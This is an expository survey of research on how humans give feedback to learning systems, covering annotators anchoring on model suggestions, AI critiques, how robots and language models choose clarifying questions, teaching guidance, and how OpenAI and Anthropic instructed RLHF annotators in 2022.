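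Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey then tested questions from robots in a 2009 conference paper and a 2012 journal article. They varied whether a question included context, the robot's prediction, how uncertain the robot was, and a request for feedback about the sensor data behind the prediction. A hidden operator controlled the robots. One was a toy that watched people build with blocks and asked about colours and shapes, and the other guided people through a building and asked them where it was. According to *Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post about the experiments, 48 Pittsburgh residents took part. They worked against the clock and could ignore the robot.

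The same combination of information produced the most accurate answers with both robots, and it outperformed the one that a group of human–robot interaction experts had expected to do best.

The blog post reports that the robots had to put their questions in context to get correct answers, and that people took more care when a robot expressed uncertainty. The second result differs from Rosenthal and Dey's finding about labels. Perhaps a busy person needs a reason to stop and help, which a statement of uncertainty provides, while someone who has already agreed to sort emails doesn't. The post also says participants did not seem aware of the robots' uncertainty, so they may have responded to the wording without thinking about what it meant. The post is weak evidence for either explanation.

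Predictions carried little risk in these experiments because most people can check the colour of a block at a glance. An annotator deciding whether a legal summary is complete can't check a model's prediction as easily.

### When agreeing is the quickest way to finish

The effect of showing people a model's prediction can depend on their task. Quiz writers who are trying to prove the model wrong gain nothing by copying its prediction, but seeing it can help them find errors. People who label data can finish by accepting the prediction, which can lead them to repeat the model's errors.

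Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggested labels on subjective tasks, where more than one answer can be reasonable. They ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, more than 7,000 annotations and three kinds of AI assistance. Suggestions from language models made annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed how often each label appeared. Language models also appeared to perform better when tested against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without help.

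Because the tasks were subjective, this does not prove that the assisted labels were worse. But labels can become less useful even if they become more accurate. For example, suppose a task has two possible labels, the model is right 80% of the time and people working alone are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose also that people who see the model's predictions accept half of them without checking and judge the other items as they would alone.

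| | No prediction shown | Half of predictions accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 70% | 75% |
| Labels that match the model | 62% | 81% |
| Model errors that the labels correct | 70% | 35% |

Label accuracy rises by five points because the model is more accurate than the annotators. But the labels now correct only half as many of the model's errors, and the model has most to learn from those corrections. The second row shows the accuracy a developer would measure by testing the model against the labels. It rises from 62% to 81% although the model hasn't changed. The higher figure happens to be close to the model's true accuracy, but if people accepted every prediction, the model would appear perfect. Measuring agreement or consistency would not reveal the problem, since both can rise when annotators accept the same wrong predictions.

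### Explanations can strengthen the pull

Some systems make this worse by asking only about difficult items. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which items people label, and it usually picks those it is least sure about, where its predictions are least reliable. If the model is right about only 55% of these items, and people again accept half of its predictions unchecked, label accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%.

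In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2021) compared three screens: one that only asked for labels, one that also showed the model's prediction, and one that showed the prediction and explained it. The explanations helped people judge how far to trust the model and led them to give richer feedback, such as comments on what the model should take into account. But the explanations also anchored people to the model's judgement and took more effort to process. People responded differently depending on how much they knew about the task, how much experience they had with AI, and how much they enjoyed thinking problems through.

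These results are compatible. An explanation gives people something specific to object to, so someone who knows that marital status is a poor reason for a prediction can say so. Someone who doesn't know the subject may just think the prediction is better supported. A developer who collects only labels doesn't record the objections, but the labels are still affected by anchoring.

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran two controlled experiments, one with a weaker model and one with a better one, and varied whether people saw explanations and whether they could give feedback. With the weaker model, explanations frustrated people who had no way to respond to them. With the better model, the results suggested that developers shouldn't ask for detailed feedback without first explaining the prediction. People expected the model to improve whether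 or not they had given it feedback. Users who expect this may see little point in reporting errors.

Explaining how a system uses feedback may help more than giving a reason for each prediction. Kulesza and colleagues (2012) explained to some users of a music recommender how it worked and what it did with their feedback. Those users gave better feedback and were more satisfied. This kind of explanation doesn't suggest a particular answer, so it should cause less anchoring.

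### The price of disagreeing

Whether people accept a wrong suggestion also depends on how much work it takes to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were good, whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

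People who had to supply a correction were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. When a correction is required, accepting a suggestion takes one click, while rejecting it means finding and typing the right answer. A developer who adds a correction box to get more detailed feedback may therefore learn about fewer errors. One remedy is to have one person flag errors and another correct them. Another is to make accepting take as much effort as rejecting, for example by having people mark the evidence for a suggestion before accepting it. These remedies follow from the result, but the experiment did not test them.

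People's attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of their performance. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation relied too much on the model's suggestions. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so some other difference between the groups may explain this result. Hiring only sceptics would also work poorly for subjective tasks, because their opinions may differ from other people's for reasons unrelated to how carefully they work.

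### Critiques written by AI

An AI critique is a written comment on what is wrong with an output, such as "the summary gives the wrong year". Annotators can often verify a critique even if they would not have found the problem themselves. If they see only a label such as "bad summary", they have to either repeat the whole task or trust the model.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it found more bugs than paid human reviewers did.

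The critic also invented bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Teams of a person and the critic found about as many bugs as the critic by itself and invented fewer. Code suits this approach because a reviewer can run it to see whether a bug is real. A critique that calls a reply "insensitive" is harder to verify, and annotators may just adopt it.

A developer could combine two precautions from more recent work by showing annotators evidence instead of verdicts, which Jain and colleagues' results support, and having them record their own judgement first, as in PrivacyAlign. Recording a first judgement takes extra time, though, and people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

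A cheaper precaution is to hide the model's prediction from a random share of annotators and compare how often each group agrees with it. In the example above, 62% of unaided labels and 81% of assisted labels matched the model. Under the same assumptions, the share of predictions that people accepted unchecked is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 50%. In real data, this figure would also include predictions that people thought about and were rightly persuaded by. To tell the two apart, the developer needs some items with known answers that the model gets wrong.

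## What makes a question worth asking?

Even an honest, correct answer to a question may not improve a model. The developer or model choosing the questions therefore has to consider both how much an answer would help the model learn and how well a person can answer.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, illustrate what makes a question worth asking with the example of Terry, a forum user who wants help configuring a computer that runs Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Terry has left out some details, so a helper could sensibly ask which version of Ubuntu Terry has. Asking about the make of Terry's wifi card would waste time, because it probably has nothing to do with the problem. A helper could also ask whether Terry has one particular version of Ubuntu with one particular kernel (the core of the operating system) and type of processor. A "yes" would be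 very informative, but Terry is more likely to answer "no" or "I don't know".

### The expected value of an answer

Rao and Daumé score each question with an idea from decision theory called the expected value of perfect information. If p is the post, q a question and a one of its possible answers, then

value of q = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. P(a | p, q) is the probability that the question will bring answer a, and U(p + a) is how useful the post would be with that answer added.

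Suppose that asking for the Ubuntu version has two equally likely answers, one that would give the post a utility of 0.9 and one that would give it 0.7. The question's value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. Suppose the very specific question has a 90% chance of a "no", which leaves the post's utility at 0.5, and a 10% chance of a "yes", which raises it to 1.0. Its value is only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55, even though a "yes" would improve the post more than either answer about the Ubuntu version.

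To decide whether to ask anything, the helper also has to subtract the post's current utility. If that is 0.5, the first question adds 0.30 and the second adds 0.05. This doesn't change the questions' order, but even the best question may add too little to be worth Terry's time.

The formula partly accounts for how well people can answer, because a question Terry can't answer will probably get an "I don't know", which adds nothing. But it doesn't account for mistakes. If Terry misremembers the version, the formula gives the wrong answer the same value as a right one.

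### Learning from a help forum

Software that uses this formula has to estimate the probabilities and utilities. Rao and Daumé trained a model to estimate them with 77,097 examples from three computing sites on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each example contained a post, the first question another user asked about it, and the author's answer, either a reply or an edit to the post.

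Given a new post, the model works in four steps:

1. A search program finds ten similar posts and collects the questions and answers that go with them.
2. A neural network estimates how likely each question is to bring each of the answers.
3. A second network estimates how useful the post would be with each answer added.
4. The model combines these estimates and ranks the ten questions.

The researchers trained the second network to score the author's real answer near 1 and answers from the nine other posts near 0. It therefore learned to recognise the kind of answer that authors give, whether or not that answer helped anyone solve the problem. The estimated probabilities also don't have to add up to 1, so the final score can rank questions but isn't a true expected value.

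Ten experts in Unix-based systems then judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts per post. Each expert chose the best question and marked any others that seemed reasonable. They rarely agreed on the best one (a kappa of 0.15) but agreed much more often on which were reasonable (0.58). Most posts had several good questions, so the researchers counted a model's first choice as "best" if either expert had picked it.

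| How the method ranked the questions | First choice was "best" | First choice was reasonable to both experts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 17.5% | 26.4% |
| Short word sequences | 19.4% | 25.6% |
| An earlier method for ranking forum comments | 23.1% | 33.6% |
| Neural network given the post and question | 21.9% | 31.6% |
| Neural network given the post and answer | 24.1% | 32.3% |
| Neural network given the post, question and answer | 25.2% | 34.4% |
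| Expected value | 27.7% | 36.1% |

The expected-value model did best, and networks that took likely answers into account beat the one that didn't. But the ten candidates always included the question that someone had asked about the post, and training had taught the models to recognise such questions. When Rao and Daumé removed that question, the neural models still beat the simpler methods but no longer differed significantly from each other. The formula is a clear way to think about questions, but this experiment gives little evidence that it finds better questions than an ordinary neural network.

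### What people ask when they are learning

A robot learning a physical task can ask about an action it has just performed, request a demonstration, or ask about one feature of the task, such as the height from which to pour. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, called these label, demonstration and feature questions. They had 12 participants play the learner to find out which kind people naturally ask.

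Participants watched two videos of each of four tasks, such as scooping with a block and pouring into a bowl. They asked an experimenter questions, then tried the task themselves. Each person asked an average of about 41 questions, of which 82% were about features, 14% were about whether an action was right, and 4% were requests for a demonstration.

Feature questions may be popular because one answer covers many cases. A learner who finds out that either hand can be used never has to ask about hands again, whereas a learner who is told that one attempt was acceptable learns little about the next. Participants may also have asked for fewer demonstrations because they could replay the videos as often as they liked.

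Participants also made their questions easy to answer. About 81% needed only a yes or no, and participants used a gesture or action in 59% of the feature questions. One held up a green circle and asked whether the top circle had to be green. A robot can also show what it means when something is hard to put into words, such as the angle of its wrist.

In a second experiment, 18 people guided the arm of a humanoid robot called Simon to teach it to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. Simon then asked two scripted questions about each skill. The examples in the table come from a news release by Georgia Tech (2012), where the researchers worked.

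| Type of question | Example | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | People who found it smartest | People who found it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour salt like this?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?" | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | "Can I pour salt from any height?" | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 | 5 |

People judged feature questions the smartest, and that result is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but the differences in ease could be (p = 0.21). Feature questions took longer to answer than label questions, mainly because a few people didn't understand them at first. Without those cases, feature questions took 4.1 seconds to answer on average.

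A question that sounds smart doesn't necessarily teach the robot more. Simon wasn't running a learning algorithm, so the experiment couldn't measure what it would have learned from each type of question. Participants also disagreed about which type was most informative. Simon asked each type about only one skill, so participants' opinions of the skill may have affected their opinions of the questions.

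Questions that are easy to answer can also produce misleading feedback. Most participants answered the feature questions with a plain yes or no, although one complained that the right answer about pouring height was "it depended". Another approved a movement for pouring cereal but wrote afterwards that it would work only with a full box. A robot that recorded the "yes" would learn a rule that fails when the box is half empty. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to handle answers such as "sometimes".

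The best questions also depend on the task. In *Task Matters*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied 14 pairs of people. One person in each pair had to organise a refrigerator and mix a cocktail the way the other would at home, and could learn the other's preferences only by asking. For the refrigerator, nine of the 14 learners first asked about general preferences, then about details such as where to put the yoghurt. For the cocktail, ten kept switching between preferences and practical matters such as quantities. Every pair did the refrigerator first, so part of the difference may have come from getting to know each other.

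### When should a robot ask?

A good question can still be unwelcome if it interrupts the teacher. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, compared four ways of timing a robot's questions. Twenty-four people taught the robot, Simon, simple concepts using pairs of paper shapes. To teach "house", defined as a pink triangle above a square of any colour, they showed Simon examples and said whether each was a house.

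Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the examples so far and asked about the pair of shapes on which those rules disagreed most. If half of them classified a pair as a house and half didn't, either answer would eliminate half the rules. Depending on the session, Simon asked:

- never
- after every example the teacher labelled
- only when the last example had taught it nothing, or when more than 80% of possible examples would teach it nothing
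- only when the teacher said "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule. The teachers also tended to overestimate how much it had learned, which could lead them to stop too early. Simon learned significantly better in all three sessions with questions, with no significant difference between them. But the session without questions always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

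People disagreed about how often they wanted the robot, Simon, to ask questions. Constant questions annoyed some teachers but made the task easiest for others, who didn't have to think. When participants had to choose between inviting questions and letting Simon decide when to ask, two-thirds preferred to invite them. With 24 people, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

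Teachers were free to ignore Simon's questions. Cakmak and colleagues expected teachers to answer a larger share when Simon asked less often, but teachers answered the largest share when it asked every time. The quality of the questions may explain this. Simon could ask the teacher to change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask about a pair it already understood before it could reach one it didn't. These pointless questions were more common when Simon asked less often, and teachers often noticed them. In the session where Simon decided when to ask, most of the questions teachers ignored were pointless. The researchers suspect that such questions also made teachers less willing to answer the useful ones.

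### The most uncertain question can be the hardest

Simon's method of eliminating half the rules works when the teacher knows the right answer, but it can fail when a robot asks about preferences. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a household robot that has to learn how fast its user would like it to move. Every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite. The robot could show the user movements at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second and ask which is better. A reliable answer would eliminate half the possible speeds, but the user can't see the difference and has to guess.

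Volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, can favor questions that users can only answer by guessing. It looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most possible preferences. With two options, its score depends only on the overall chance of each answer and is highest when both chances are 50%. An even split can mean that half of all users would firmly choose A and half would firmly choose B, or that every user would be guessing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same robot movement as both options gets the highest possible score, although the answer provides no information. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the software that searches for questions usually settles on one with a lower score.

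Their alternative is to choose the question with the greatest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preferences).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, it is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences. It is high when the person has to guess. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

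If people prefer the speed closer to their favourite, asking them to choose between 3 and 7 metres per second divides the range at 5, and so does asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The table uses made-up figures for how often people choose the speed they prefer.

| Speeds shown | People choose the one they prefer | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
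| 5 and 5 | (no difference) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 55% | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 3 and 7 | 95% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal would treat all three questions as equally good. With information gain, the third question is about 100 times as valuable as the second, though in reality someone whose favourite speed is close to 5 would find the third hard too.

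In four simulated tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers from the simulated users than choosing them by volume removal. The test was favourable because the simulated users answered according to the same formula that the robot's learning algorithm was built on. Questions chosen at random led to only slightly more wrong answers than those chosen by information gain. Much of the benefit for users may therefore have come from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects.

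Bıyık and colleagues also tested the method on people. They had 15 participants for simulations of driving and of tossing objects into baskets, and 12 for a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

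The researchers added a rule for when to stop. The robot subtracts a penalty for each question, based on burdens such as the user's time, from the question's information gain, and stops when the penalty exceeds the gain for every available question. The developer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Like the information-gain rule, the stopping rule relies on an accurate model of how people choose. If the model overestimates how well users can tell two movements apart, the robot will ask questions that are too hard and give the answers too much weight.

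### Letting a language model write the questions

Rao and Daumé's model chose from questions that other people had asked, and Bıyık and colleagues' robots could ask only which movement was better. A language model can instead write a new question in response to a person's last answer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether this was a better way to learn someone's preferences than asking for a written description.

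A study of 388 people covered three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. For the articles, two further groups labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

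Predictions based on GPT-4's questions were better than those based on written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers also took into account how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three subjects, though the difference was not significant for the stolen bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

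People may leave things out of a description because they don't think of them until they see a case. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information about the person, though this could be chance.

The questions could also have changed people's preferences. To check, Li and colleagues compared how the groups judged the new cases and found no sign that talking to GPT-4 had shifted their answers. But with only 20 to 30 people per method and subject, the study could have missed a small shift.

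### Training models to ask

Li and colleagues simply instructed GPT-4 to ask informative questions. Such instructions can waste people's time. In a study with 201 participants, *CollabLLM* (2025) compared an ordinary language model, the same model instructed to be proactive, and a version trained to collaborate. People spent 10.4% less time with the trained version than with the ordinary one, and 15.6% less than with the instructed one. These figures imply that the instructions alone made the work about 6% slower.

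Copying examples of good questions may not be enough either. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports that an ordinary model scored 0.50 on a writing task, and 0.46 after learning to imitate example conversations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for good questions, raised the score to 0.65.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward questions for being relevant and for being answerable by the user. They removed some of the information from real software bug reports, then had a coding agent (a language model that can edit and run programs) try to fix the bugs. In a sample of 700 cases, the missing information reduced the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%.

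The researchers measured relevance by estimating how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error messages seemed to matter most, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds of information. They measured answerability by checking whether the answer appeared in the original report. Users could typically answer requests for things they could see or copy, such as their Python version or the text of an error, but not questions about the program's internal workings.

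The researchers then trained CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before the agent starts work. They rewarded it for asking relevant, answerable questions and for avoiding questions that were generic or already answered in the report. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report. The table shows the results on 250 bugs.

| What the agent received | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
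|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report only | 22.4% | – |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to CLARITI's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the more useful result is that it did about as well with 41% fewer questions. In one case, a user reported odd gaps in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, whereas GPT-5 asked about spacing in an intermediate file that most users would never have opened.

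Removing the answerability reward eliminated almost all the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its instructions with useless text. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too little to explain the large drop in success. An early version of the model, trained only by imitation, had a slightly higher share (38.2%) but fixed only 24.2% of bugs, perhaps because it asked just 1.5 questions on average. The experiment shows that the reward mattered, but the reason is unclear. A real user may also know things that the report leaves out, or be unable to find things that it includes.

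### A test with people

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions before it creates an image. The value of a question depends on what the image is for. If someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, the type of wood in the table hardly matters for a family blog but could matter a great deal for a furniture catalogue.

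The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. The model in training questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and earned a reward for each missing detail that appeared in its final description. When the simulated user answered one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% for the untrained model. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

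In a preregistered study, 76 people then used both models, with no details removed for them. In each of 456 rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
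| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered 43% fewer questions with the trained model and got images that were closer to the photograph. But the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. They also saved time, but this doesn't prove that the task took less mental effort, which the researchers didn't measure. The trained model wrote much less hidden reasoning, which may have shortened the wait between questions.

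They suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had already communicated what mattered. Longer questions might also have put people off, although the better images make this less likely to explain the whole difference. The improvement in similarity was small in absolute terms, and software measured it, so it isn't clear how much users would notice or care.

Participants could also look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer. Someone who asks for a picture of a family breakfast usually has no photograph to consult, and may not have thought about the table until they read the model's question about it.

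## Do instructions and training improve feedback?

Developers can also improve feedback by telling people what the learner needs. Some give a few lines of advice on which examples to show, while others write long labelling rules and test annotators before hiring them. Instructions can make feedback more helpful or raise agreement, but they don't always do both.

### Showing a learner the right examples

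Suppose a program has to learn which parcels count as heavy. It draws the line halfway between the heaviest parcel labelled "light" and the lightest labelled "heavy". If the limit is 5 kilograms, someone can teach it almost perfectly by labelling two parcels, one weighing 4.9 kilograms and the other 5.1.

People rarely teach this way. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, most people began with the most extreme items and nobody used the two closest to the line. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) cite this result in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, where they tested whether short instructions could get people to choose better examples.

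In their first experiment, 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. In one version, faces had 16 features with two possible values each, and a face was angry if the outer ends of its brows were raised and its mouth turned down. Participants knew this rule, and the screen highlighted the features that mattered. The software gave every face the right label, so participants' feedback could be unhelpful but not wrong.

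Half of them got no advice on how to teach, but learned that whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would earn extra money. The other half got these steps:

1. Show one angry face.
2. Change every feature that doesn't matter, and show the result as another angry face.
3. Change one feature that matters, and show the result as a face that isn't angry. Change it back and do the same with the other features that matter.

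The steps eliminate wrong rules quickly. For each of the 16 features, a rule can require one value, require the other, or ignore the feature, so the robot starts with 3¹⁶ possible rules, or about 43 million. The first angry face leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The second differs from it in all 14 irrelevant features, which proves that none of them matters and leaves four rules. Two faces that aren't angry then leave only the correct rule.

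A teacher who changes the irrelevant features one at a time needs 17 faces instead of four. This strategy was common, perhaps because it would suit a human pupil, who might struggle to notice 14 changes at once.

| | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People whose examples left only the right rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| People who achieved this with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
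| Robot's average accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

Accuracy is a strict measure here, because the robot answered "Not sure" unless all the remaining rules gave the same answer. But the difference is large, and the promise of extra money had not been enough to get people to teach well. People with guidance also finished sooner.

Only 17 of the 80 people with guidance followed it perfectly, although 57 reported no problems. Most showed the two angry faces correctly but made mistakes in step 3, where they had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. A screen that stores earlier faces might solve this. Cakmak and Thomaz also suggest letting the person show the two angry faces and having the robot ask about the remaining features one by one.

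Many learning problems have no known best sequence of examples, so the researchers also tested a rule of thumb, which was to vary the examples that belong to the category and to choose examples outside it that almost belong. For a spam filter, this would mean showing it varied spam and legitimate emails that look like spam.

- **Faces:** Forty people who got the rule of thumb taught better than people without guidance, but worse than those with the steps. Some didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop.
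- **Polar bears:** Forty people taught a program to tell photos of polar bears from photos of other animals by their colours. Those with guidance chose more animals in snow, and their programs were more accurate after five photos (p = 0.046). By the end, both groups' programs were almost perfect.
- **Mouse gestures:** Forty people taught a program to recognise the Greek letter alpha by drawing letters with a mouse. Final accuracy was significantly higher with guidance.

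An example that seems borderline to a person may not be borderline for the learner. Guided participants often chose a particular photo of a panda, which looks like a polar bear to a person but not to a program that compares only colours. Whether the advice helps also depends on the learner, since some learn better from easy examples first. The researchers had told participants exactly what to teach, whereas someone training a filter on their own idea of junk mail may not know where the borderline is.

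*Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) compares such guidance to a dog-training video, which gives owners steps to follow without explaining how dogs learn. Explaining an algorithm would take longer, and even people who understood it might not work out which examples to show. In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, music listeners gave better feedback after an explanation of how the recommender worked, but a music recommender may be easier to explain than a robot's learning algorithm.

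### One standard or many opinions

Labelling instructions can have opposite aims. A researcher studying what people consider hateful wants annotators to give their own opinions, while a company enforcing a hate speech policy wants them all to apply the same rules. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these the descriptive and prescriptive paradigms. They argue that many datasets serve neither purpose because their creators never chose between the two.

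To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition of hate speech. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

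| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% |

The detailed guidelines raised agreement. Asking about "criteria" instead of personal feelings did not raise it when annotators had only a short definition. These annotators also disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinions, which suggests that they too were relying on their own views.

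Higher agreement doesn't make the answers right, as with the phones in Dell and colleagues' study. A rule that every post containing a certain insult is hateful would be easy to apply, but it would mislabel posts that quote the insult to criticise it.

The same can happen with less obvious mistakes. Röttger and colleagues cite research showing that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If the people who write the guidelines have the same tendency, annotators who follow the guidelines carefully will repeat the error.

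Low agreement also means different things under the two approaches. If a developer wants one standard, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. If the developer wants opinions, disagreement may be the information it wants.

### When examples become templates

Guidelines usually include examples, which can cause problems when annotators write data instead of labelling it. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them made up of questions. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected items followed that pattern.

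In one dataset, all three example questions about the length of events used the words "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions annotators wrote. In another, 36% of the example questions asked for a name, compared with almost 60% of the collected questions.

These figures alone don't prove that annotators copied the examples, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about time. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions with and without examples in the instructions. When the instructions included examples, 68% of the questions about time used "how long", compared with 38% when they didn't. Among questions about people and things in a text, 32% asked for a name when there were examples, compared with 8% when there were none. The study was small, but the effect was in the same direction in both tasks.

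A model trained on such data can learn the pattern instead of the task. On DROP, the dataset that often requires arithmetic, a model trained only on questions that fitted the pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions but 31.8 on questions that did not fit it. When the training data included both kinds, the model scored 78.9 on the questions that did not fit, so they were not inherently harder.

For six other datasets, the researchers trained two sizes of the language model T5 on all the data. The smaller model scored about 5 points lower on questions outside the pattern, and the larger one about 1.4 points lower. Today's models are far larger and may be less sensitive to such patterns, but a test with too many questions of one kind can still misrepresent what a model can do.

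Adding more examples may not help if they are all alike. In datasets where annotators used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions, the instructions tended to contain relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend building a varied pool and showing each annotator a different random selection. Cakmak and Thomaz's guidance avoids copying by describing how examples should differ without supplying any. Varied examples might also reduce the anchoring that Schoch and colleagues worried about when people evaluate text.

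### How OpenAI and Anthropic instructed annotators in 2022

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic described almost opposite ways of instructing the people who trained their models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the two. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers said openly that they were "aligning to our preferences". When choosing labellers, they compared applicants' answers with their own and counted agreement below 75% against an applicant. They also graded applicants' replies to sensitive requests.

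Anthropic's researchers wanted a helpful and harmless assistant, but they mostly let annotators interpret these words "as they see fit". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they did not select annotators by how often they agreed about which reply was better. According to Coyne, they looked mainly for varied and sophisticated conversations with the model, and banned only a few annotators for very poor work. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be about as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

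OpenAI reported that its annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators about 63% of the time. These figures measure agreement between different groups of people judging different replies, so they don't show that OpenAI's instructions caused the difference.

OpenAI's screening could also have raised agreement even if the instructions had no effect. Suppose half of all applicants match the researchers' choices 85% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, with independent errors. Two randomly chosen applicants would agree on 62.5% of comparisons. If OpenAI hired only from the first half, agreement would rise to 74.5%.

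Whether annotators should be screened for agreement with researchers depends on their role. Coyne describes three possible roles. Annotators can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have some authority to decide how a model should behave because they represent the public. Screening suits the first role, which was OpenAI's stated aim. It would defeat the purpose of a project to find out what the public thinks, because it removes people who disagree with the researchers.

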